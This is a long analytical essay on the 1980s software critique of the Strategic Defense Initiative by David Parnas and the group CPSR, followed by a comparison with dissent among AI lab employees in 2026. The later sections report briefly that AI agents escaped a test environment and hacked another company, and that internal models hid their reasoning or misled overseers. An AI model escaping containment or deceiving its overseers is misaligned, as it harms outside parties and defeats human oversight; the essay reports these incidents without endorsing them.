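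Members disagreed about what kind of objection to make. Lucy Suchman, one of the founders, asked whether they should call the militarisation of computing wrong or argue only that the systems would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of computers, and most of the group's early public statements did so. In a newspaper advertisement, for example, CPSR warned that a computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war by accident. This approach let people with different politics work together and gave CPSR an argument that other peace groups could not make, but it left the moral objection in the background.

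### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to build artificial intelligence and the machines to run it. The programme cost about $1 billion over ten years. Its planners chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers included these applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress.

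This programme became one of CPSR's first targets. Public Sphere Project's announcement of the group's dissolution, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, says CPSR was founded in 1981 to question the programme, which cannot be right because the programme started two years later. In a 1984 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote that artificial intelligence, like any computer system, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Programmers can prepare a machine only for circumstances that somebody has thought of, and a war will produce others. The three authors concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions whose consequences could be devastating.

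Most computer scientists did not join them. DARPA's managers had long funded the field, and supporters, including some at PARC, thought the programme could transform research for generations. Finn and DuPont describe CPSR's opposition as uneasy. Its members were asking colleagues to oppose an agency that funded much of their work, over dangers that were still years away. The programme continued despite their opposition.

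### Parnas resigns

The SDI Organization asked a panel of specialists to identify the computing problems it would have to solve before deploying a missile defense. Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, was on the panel. The position paid $1,000 a day, according to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the dispute to computing students.

On 28 June 1985 Parnas resigned and sent the SDI Organization eight short essays explaining why. In the published version, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he stressed that he had never objected to defense work. He had consulted on military projects for years, including more than eight on software for military aircraft, so officials could not easily describe him as an opponent of weapons in general. According to Science Codex's *Who Speaks For Science?*, news of his resignation reached the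 front page of the New York Times.

Parnas also attacked the panel, writing that none of its members had built real battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued. Some people had told him privately that the software was impossible but that the project should go on because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest but did not answer, and objected instead that the Pentagon judged software research badly and wasted much of the money. A financial interest does not make an expert wrong about software, but Parnas's judgement was more credible because he had given up the same income.

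CPSR sold copies of the essays through its newsletter, although Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing. Some of his colleagues elsewhere went further. Eight people in Berkeley's computer science division promised to refuse SDI money in their *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

### Why nobody could trust the program

Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Engineers can describe most traditional products with continuous mathematics, in which a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output, so they can use analysis and tests to rule out surprises. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can make it behave completely differently. Computer circuits have many states too, but they consist of small repeated units, and engineers can test one unit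 exhaustively, while software rarely repeats in this way.

The battle-management program would have to find missiles, track them, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. To write it, programmers would need to make assumptions about how Soviet warheads and decoys behaved. The Soviet Union could make those assumptions wrong by changing either one, even on the day of the attack.

The program would also run on a network that the attack was likely to damage. Parnas knew of software that kept working when parts of a system failed, but only under favourable conditions that would not hold in a nuclear war. Engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, and the failures were rare and independent of one another. The system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

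Realistic testing might have revealed the mistakes caused by wrong assumptions, but no one could imitate a full Soviet attack. When programmers make even a minor change to a military aircraft's software, they test it on the ground and then in flights that closely imitate combat, and errors still turn up in battle.

The last safeguard is repairing software once it is in use. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to correct software at sea, and Parnas mentioned trucks from Vietnam whose walls still had notes about errors in the computers inside. In his experience, software became reliable only through such corrections. A missile defense would probably be used only once, in a battle too short for anyone to find and fix an error, and people would have to rely on it without ever having seen it work.

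Parnas examined possible solutions in several essays. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the programs he had seen proved were all well under 500 lines, and here the specification might be wrong. The artificial intelligence of the time often copied rules of thumb from human experts, and no one was an expert at picking out warheads among decoys in flight. Better programming methods reduced errors, but they worked best for people who had built something similar before. Parnas wrote that even if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, he could not do it.

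Parnas's argument shows that nobody could know in advance whether a missile defense system would work. He sometimes went further and said that such a system could not be built, but a team could write the program, and it might work in an attack. Knowing in advance mattered because Reagan had asked for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A president who gave up the country's own missiles because of the defense would need good reason to trust it, and a system that merely happened to work could not provide one.

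### Three layers and one shared fault

SDI's planners expected to attack missiles at several stages: while the rockets were burning, while the warheads were coasting through space, and as they fell towards their targets. Each layer would catch what the earlier ones had missed. Robert Jastrow's 1984 calculation relied on this idea, combining three layers that each stopped 80 percent.

If an attack has 10,000 warheads and each of the three layers of defense stops 90 percent of those that reach it, about 1,000 get past the first layer, 100 past the second and 10, or 0.1 percent of the total, past the third. This assumes that the layers fail independently, so that a warhead that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

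Now suppose that all three layers use the same program to recognise warheads, and that it mistakes one type for a decoy. If a tenth of the warheads are of that type, each layer would still stop 90 percent of the full attack when tested alone. But the second and third layers would miss the same 1,000 warheads as the first, so all 1,000 would get through. The leakage would be 10 percent, a hundred times the earlier figure.

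Even a much smaller shared fault would make the estimate far too low. If only 100 of the 10,000 warheads were of the type that fools every layer, and the remaining failures were independent, about 107 would get through instead of 10. A fault could also shut down the whole defense at once. If the chance of that were one in ten, and the defense otherwise worked perfectly, an average of 1,000 warheads would get through, but in any actual war the number would be either none or all 10,000.

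The assumption that failures are independent is reasonable when parts break at random but poor for design errors, because every copy of a program contains the same mistake and an intelligent opponent will look for it.

### The Eastport panel's design

The rest of Parnas's panel, the Eastport Study Group, published its answer in December 1985 as *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired the group, and Charles Seitz of Caltech did much of the work of assembling the report. The group concluded that the hardware and software for a strategic defense were "within the capabilities" of technology that could be developed within several years.

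The panel conceded a good deal to Parnas, although its position sounds like a flat contradiction of his. It accepted that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the complete system short of a war, and that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof would not be enough. It also criticised SDI's contractors for designing the weapons and sensors first and expecting battle management to account for less than 5 percent of the cost. It judged the designs it had seen unfeasible because they needed excessively complex software that nobody could adequately test.

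The panel's own solution was to change the design so that the program could be simpler. Satellites would work in local groups, relying mostly on information gathered nearby, and report only summaries to a central command. The panel calculated that tight coordination, for example to keep two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent, and it was willing to give that up. If the groups hardly depended on one another, engineers could test a few and work out how the whole system would perform.

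The panel pointed out that the United States already trusted its nuclear missile force, though it had never tested the whole force by launching every missile at once. If missiles had hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners could estimate how many of a large force would do so, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. This was the best technical reply to Parnas, who had treated the lack of a full-scale test as fatal. The panel showed that smaller tests can be enough when the parts are independent.

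The comparison is less convincing for tasks the enemy can interfere with. A Soviet planner could do little to make an American missile fly off course, but could choose decoys to fool American sensors. Satellites that work separately will still fail together if they all run the same faulty recognition program. The panel recommended extensive redundancy and programs that checked one another, which would help only if the programmers had not made the same wrong assumption. It also left open how far designers should plan for attacks on the defense itself, which it considered outside its expertise, although such attacks were one of Parnas's reasons for expecting the network to fail.

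The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* made a similar case for many small computers with separate programs. It argued that critics had wrongly imagined one huge program at a single command centre. But Parnas had described a network of computers, so the objection applied better to other critics than to him.

In a covering memorandum of early 1986, the SDI Organization agreed that battle management was potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to hold up everything else. Parnas may deserve some credit for that, since the Eastport Study Group thanked him in its report and shared several of his conclusions. But an official study completed almost two years earlier had already warned against leaving the software until last.

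### The MIT debate and McCarthy's statement

CPSR brought the two sides together at MIT in 1985, where Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued against Seitz and Cohen. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, explained that planners wanted every part of the system to share a consistent database of missile tracks, and some of the audience laughed. Quickly making data consistent across computers scattered in space is difficult even when they are not under attack.

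Seitz argued that engineers understood hierarchical systems well and could build and test them in modules. Parnas asked for the kind of confidence drivers have when they turn the ignition key. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of complex software that worked, Parnas answered that a president could not ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war the way NASA could postpone a launch.

Bowyer sums up the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and thinks that Parnas's argument survived. That is broadly right about the debate, but it undersells the Eastport report, which proposed a way of testing. Parnas and Seitz also took different aims from the same speech by Reagan. Parnas held SDI to the promise of making nuclear weapons obsolete, while Seitz emphasised the more modest call for a long research programme that would begin to remove the threat. A system might well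 contribute to that more modest aim without making nuclear weapons obsolete.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected to the way his colleagues used their authority. In *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), a draft dated 7 August 1985, he wrote that no principle of computer science ruled out writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. Some large projects had failed, but others had succeeded, including AT&T's telephone switching software, which ran to nearly 50 million lines. He feared that critics had exaggerated the relevance of their knowledge "to support the anti-SDI cause".

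McCarthy was right that no theorem forbids a very large program, and his complaint was a good answer to critics such as Anthony Ralston, who had said nobody could write so many correct lines. It did not answer Parnas, who said at MIT that his argument did not depend on the program's size. Telephone engineers can watch their software handle real calls every day and fix the errors they find, and callers are not trying to defeat it.

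McCarthy came closer to the real disagreement in a second draft of the *Statement on SDI*, dated 24 December. He accused his colleagues of "wishful thinking" and proposed surveying large projects to find out what share of failures, delays and extra costs software caused. His impression was that hardware caused far more trouble, in which case planners could afford to spend much more on programming. The survey was a sensible idea, but McCarthy admitted his impression came only from newspapers. The space programme also had the tests and postponements that a missile defense would lack.

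### A defense that might fail

Supporters also argued that a missile defense could be useful even if its software was unreliable. The Eastport panel did not expect the first deployments to be nearly perfect, but it expected them to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet planner less certain of the result. In 2001, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument, saying that even a missile defense that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice.

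Parnas's conclusion helps this argument. If the Americans could not establish before a war that the defense worked, the Soviet Union could hardly be sure that it would fail. A Soviet planner who needed to destroy particular missile silos in a first strike would not know which would survive. Deterrence requires only enough doubt to make an attack seem too risky.

But the same doubt gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. The United States would also have kept depending on retaliation, which Reagan had hoped to escape. Parnas therefore had a strong case against Reagan's stated goal and a much weaker one against a limited defense. The value of a limited defense depended on its cost and the Soviet response, and a software engineer had no special knowledge of either.

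Later American plans were to defend against a much smaller attack, either a few missiles from a hostile country or an accidental launch. Bowyer suggests that designers could build in enough spare capacity against such a threat to regain some confidence. But they still would not know what they were facing, which was the weakness Parnas had identified in 1985. When the engineer Nira Schwartz accused the contractor TRW of exaggerating how well its software recognised warheads, a review team replied that the programs worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about the enemy's warheads and decoys.

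### How programmers gained a hearing

Physicists had led the arguments over missile defense since the 1960s, and computing specialists gained their own authority only gradually. By Slayton's account in Science Codex, the Defense Department put more of them on its expert panels as their status rose. Parnas got his seat this way, and his resignation made news because an official adviser was contradicting the programme he advised.

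Computer scientists still found it harder than physicists to settle a dispute. Slayton explains in the abstract of *Speaking as scientists* that physicists treated missile defense as a set of simple systems that obeyed natural laws, and reached a measure of consensus. Computing professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them, and remained divided between theory and practice. Parnas and McCarthy, both respected computer scientists, illustrate the division. McCarthy asked for a principle that made the software impossible, while Parnas relied on decades of watching programmers make mistakes. Nobody could calculate the number of fatal errors in an unwritten program the way a physicist can calculate how much a laser beam will spread.

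Officials who wanted to continue with SDI could therefore cite one group of experts against another. The software argument got wide attention, but there is little evidence that it reduced SDI's budget or changed a vote. Twenty years later, *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (Halpern, 2005) still listed it among the main arguments against missile defense.

### From weapons to privacy

CPSR grew quickly while it campaigned against SDI. At its peak in 1988–89 it had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. The chapters chose their own subjects, and as early as 1983 a member in San Jose complained that the organisation was drifting away from nuclear weapons. Members took up working conditions, electronic voting and participatory design, a Scandinavian practice in which a system's future users help design it. The civil-liberties work started almost by accident, when Ornstein and Gary Chapman, the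 executive director, wanted more variety in the newsletter and people sent them good articles on civil liberties.

One of these newer subjects produced CPSR's clearest success. In 1988 it published a report on the FBI's plans to expand its national crime database, arguing that the system threatened privacy and was too unreliable to avoid false matches. The FBI then dropped a proposal to track people's movements, including those of people who had not been charged with a crime. Eric Roberts, a later CPSR president, wrote that the report received public credit for the decision. Finn and DuPont write in their main text that the FBI abandoned the whole database, but the letter they quote mentions only the tracking. Roberts was not a neutral source, but no evidence this specific connects CPSR to a decision about weapons.

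The end of the Cold War weakened interest in CPSR's original subject just as foundation grants ran out. Roberts called the financial crisis of 1989 the worst since the group's founding. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, set up by the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the programmer John Gilmore and the lyricist John Perry Barlow, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online. It was the largest donation CPSR had received. Finn and DuPont believe the money probably saved the organisation.

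It also sped up the change of direction. The next newsletter barely mentioned weapons and consisted largely of material from the donors. CPSR kept some independence, since it publicly criticised a database of businesses and households that Lotus, which Kapor had founded, had developed with Equifax. But Winograd complained in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of the civil-liberties work and that their arguments had little to do with what he knew as a computer scientist. Ornstein agreed, and Winograd suggested dividing CPSR in two. Their complaint was reasonable, because the group's members were experts on whether a program could be trusted, but most of them knew no more about free speech than other well-informed citizens.

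CPSR's Washington office was nevertheless very effective. Under Marc Rotenberg it lobbied officials directly, a departure from the educational role CPSR had set itself in 1983. In 1991 CPSR started an annual conference on computers, freedom and privacy and helped to organise the first meeting of Privacy International. In 1994 it helped to launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Rotenberg later led.

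### Decline and dissolution

Membership fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995. Funding from the Electronic Frontier Foundation ran out in about 1993–94, and CPSR kept shrinking until it dissolved in 2013. It gave its last award, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, to Chapman, who had died in 2010.

The founders tended to blame CPSR's decline on its loss of focus. The timing suggests this was at most part of the cause, because the financial crisis came before the civil liberties grant and membership was already falling after 1989. The easing of the nuclear threat and the loss of foundation money fit the dates better. The wider agenda may have made recovery harder, since people who cared mainly about privacy could now support more specialised groups, some of which CPSR had helped to create.

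The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had paid staff and a public membership, also changed subjects several times but kept growing. CPSR relied mostly on volunteers from one profession, and when Chapman left, it could not afford to replace him immediately. Ornstein also thought the chapters were a weakness, because computer specialists were unevenly spread across the country and small chapters struggled to stay together. The Public Sphere Project announcement attributed CPSR's end to a general decline of membership organisations. That may explain why CPSR never recovered in the 2000s, but not why it lost a third of its members in about two years at the end of the Cold War.

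## AI lab employees compared with the earlier scientists

Most academics who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) could refuse Pentagon money and keep their university posts. In 2026, employees of frontier AI labs who object to their companies' work depend on those companies for their salaries, shares and access to the models. But the most sought-after of these employees are much harder to replace than physicists were by 1971, and they can speak to the public far more freely than anyone at Los Alamos could.

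### Companies instead of the state

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, so the officials Szilard hoped to overrule also controlled his petition's route to the president. Later weapons programmes needed money from Congress, and opponents of missile defense could fight its funding in each annual vote. AI companies raise their own money, so Congress could stop one only by passing a law. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi.

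Anthropic's employees have a formal power that no weapons scientist had. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. But employees cannot use this power in a dispute with the founders, because they cannot exercise it alone.

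The armed forces are a customer of the AI labs. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that more than 100 Google AI employees then asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to set the same limits. Nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse these uses together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company was working on a Pentagon contract with the same safeguards.

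The atomic scientists of 1945 wanted to take a programme away from the Army, while these employees wanted their employers to turn down the Pentagon. Altman's promise matched their demand, but they can claim only part of the credit, because Anthropic had set the limits before they signed and Dean had already voiced support for its position.

### Scarce skill

Physicists were scarce in 1963 and plentiful by 1971. The best AI researchers are in a stronger position than physicists were even in 1963. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition between companies in 2025 drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

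Curi describes several decisions that researchers may have influenced. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

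The company said its policies follow what it sees in its technology. People close to the labs also told Curi that executives now considered some regulation inevitable and wanted to shape it, which could explain the support for both bills without pressure from staff. The case for staff influence is stronger for Brockman's donation, because researchers had criticised that particular group, but Curi cites no executive who gave their criticism as the reason.

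Scarcity also protects only some employees. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. That is plausible, but OpenAI has about 10,000 employees, and most of them do jobs that many other people could do.

### Pay and shares

Signers of the SDI pledge gave up possible grants, and David Parnas gave up a consulting fee of $1,000 a day. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He had refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

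Employees who own shares have a financial stake in the decisions they might object to. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering at $83 each, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. At that price, a hypothetical employee with 50,000 shares would have held $4.15 million in stock, and would lose $415,000 if a delay to a new model lowered the share price by 10 percent. Physicists at Los Alamos and Livermore had careers at stake, but a delayed weapon did not reduce their savings.

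Shares can also make dissent easier, since an employee who can sell them may no longer need the salary. An employee who has to wait years to sell probably has a stronger incentive to keep quiet. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, expects public listings to increase shareholder pressure to commercialise the technology faster, so executives will face a similar incentive.

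### What the law and the contracts forbid

Weapons scientists who passed on restricted data risked long prison terms or the death penalty. AI companies rely mainly on confidentiality agreements, which they can enforce through dismissal and lawsuits. Stealing trade secrets can be a crime, but an employee can warn of a danger without revealing them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Whistleblower laws did not help them because these laws usually cover reports of illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California has since passed an AI law with whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

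A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would do more to close this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report, among other things, that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026 and that it was still pending in November.

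American labour law may already give AI lab employees some protection. Astral Codex Ten points out that it protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Safety demands such as better staffing of safety teams might count as working conditions. A strike purely over danger to the public would not be protected, so the company could fire the strikers. This is a blogger's reading of the law, and a court might disagree.

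In practice, AI lab employees say things in public that weapons scientists could not. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, the authorities did not let him discuss his reasons with colleagues. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on social media that he was quitting because both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Ghaffary. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote the same day that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

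In Albert Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit encouraged others to use their voice. In a New York Times report that The Irish Times reprinted, a dozen employees of several companies described group chats and private dinners where staff discussed how to organise. Some urged executives to pause development. That week a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged employees who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

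The technical details are much better protected. In October Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, "employee-like access" to its systems, but excluded the models' architectures, or internal designs. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin could criticize the Sentinel missile defense using published physics and a few declassified facts. Outsiders can likewise test an AI model once a company releases it, but they know almost nothing about an unreleased one.

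### A letter that the executives signed

In late July employees of several labs published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, more than 1,100 people had signed when the letter came out, and 1,224 had signed a day later. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

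None of the earlier campaigns had support like this from the people in charge. In 1945 Arthur Compton forwarded his staff's report on the bomb but joined in recommending against what it proposed. Executives' signatures made the 2026 letter harder for the government to dismiss and much safer for junior employees to sign, but they also make it weaker evidence of dissent. A company that fears its rivals could well want the government to be able to slow all of them at once, and endorsing the letter did not commit it to slowing down alone.

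The signatures far outnumber the 70 on Szilard's Chicago petition, but the workforce is also much larger. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided each company's signers as of 28 July by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The SDI pledge of 1985–1986 is a good comparison because figures survive for whole departments.

| Appeal | Workforce | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI pledge | 56 physicists at Princeton | 42 | 75% |
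| SDI pledge | 73 physicists at Illinois | 53 | 73% |
| Pacing the Frontier | 5,567 employees of Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| Pacing the Frontier | 10,473 employees of OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier | 10,219 employees of Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Princeton and Illinois had unusually high shares, but across the 20 leading physics departments, 57 percent of the faculty signed. The company figures understate support among researchers because they include lawyers, salespeople and all other staff. If only a third of Anthropic's employees did research, and every signer came from that third, about 29 percent of its researchers would have signed, which is still only half the physicists' share.

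The physicists also promised more, though many worked in fields that SDI would not have funded. The July letter's signers gave up nothing, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they had their employer's approval. OpenAI's total later rose to 394 signers, or 3.8 percent of the July headcount, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before.

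### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and on alignment, which means making models follow human intentions. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside the company.

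In September, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with an outside safety researcher, whom Constantin (2026) identifies in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* as Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

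OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a public note on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the three that the whole industry should preserve monitorability, the ability to check what a model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning.

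The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and colleagues argue that such conversations were part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. They say Wang had already asked the company to remove her access to an executive's account when she accidentally opened a sensitive email through it, and that she reported this within minutes.

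Nobody outside OpenAI can yet settle the dispute. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people use them for privacy. The company might be unable to describe the breach without revealing the secret. But it gave the three different reasons on the same afternoon and later referred to a more serious breach that it would not specify. That gives some support to their claim that the stated reasons were a pretext. Astral Codex Ten goes too far in writing that the accusations "now seem to be false".

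J. Robert Oppenheimer received written charges and a hearing, which left a record that the government could later re-examine. But a private employer in the United States can usually dismiss someone without a hearing, so retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues make this point about a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies doing.

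Being fired by one company damages a career less than losing a security clearance did, because it does not shut a person out of the whole field. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. The three were more concerned about the colleagues they left behind, who they said were now afraid to speak. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and to answer their questions by 13 November.

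Other employees left by choice. In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies needed the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

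### Rivals

The Franck Report predicted that the American head start would last several years. No AI lab in 2026 has a comparable lead. At least four American companies train frontier models, and The Irish Times notes that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive ones. If every researcher at one lab stopped work, the other labs would keep working and could hire some of the strikers.

Executives give this as a reason not to slow down alone. Altman told employees in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the idea. But the companies fear that an agreement among themselves could break antitrust law. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will pace development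 only if the whole industry does.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees could make the agreement instead. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might each promise to strike if their company built a design too hard to monitor, so neither company would need to fear the other. The blog concedes that such a pact might be illegal and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design. AI researchers at rival American firms can message each other every day, which is a practical advantage over the Pugwash scientists. But Pugwash included Soviet scientists whom their leaders trusted, and a strike pact between employees of two San Francisco companies would have no comparable way to influence Beijing.

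### Who can act on a warning

The government kept Szilard's petition secret until 1958, but a warning from an AI employee can reach the public within hours. Much of the public is receptive. Almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, according to an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. In an NBC exit poll from the November midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some of those voters were probably thinking about data centers near their homes, much as residents of Chicago's suburbs had thought about nearby warheads in 1968.

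Legislators from both parties responded to Coxon's posts, but unlike the opponents of the Safeguard missile defense, they had no budget line to cut. Limiting AI training would require a new law, with either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Democrats won both houses in November, but not by two-thirds majorities.

The companies are also trying to write the law. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt training, only one federal court in Washington could hear the request, and each order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin, who campaigns for stricter oversight, urged Anthropic's employees to object. He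 also accepts that the company had reason to fear giving wide discretion to a hostile administration.

In 2026, after heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the clauses on state law, but Wiblin thinks the changes still leave the states unable to stop a dangerous training run. The War Department had also drafted the bill for its own programme in 1945, and public criticism from scientists helped to defeat it.

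Warnings about unreleased models are especially hard for outsiders to check. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

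Anonymous sources are weaker evidence than testimony under oath. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Legislators have already missed one important warning. House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, wrote in their October letter that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained similar internal warnings about reactors in 1972 by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law covers federal agencies, not private companies.

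### If AI systems take over the research

AI researchers could lose their leverage because of the systems they are building, whereas physicists lost much of theirs when jobs ran short. The signers of the July letter wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic has made this automation the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals if the effort fails. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI could start to make the researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, so they should organise while companies still need them.

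A prospectus describes what a company plans and what might go wrong, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet improve itself in this way. The best evidence that it could someday do so comes from mathematics. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. But AI research involves deciding which expensive experiments to run and judging unclear results, so success in mathematics does not show that a lab could do without its staff.

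How much leverage researchers gain by refusing to work depends on whether AI systems replace them or still need their supervision. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers and 100 of them refuse to work. If people do all the research, the lab loses 10 percent of its output. If AI systems do 80 percent of it unaided, the lab loses only 2 percent. But if a person has to direct and check every AI project, the lab again loses 10 percent. That 10 percent would also be more work than before, because each researcher would be responsible for far more.

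Safety researchers may keep their leverage longer than other lab employees. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a model could pass hard-to-detect flaws on to its successors. A careful company would therefore still need people to check its models after it no longer needed people to write code. But a company might do less checking if it were in a hurry, and with fewer people working on each model, fewer could notice a problem and report it.

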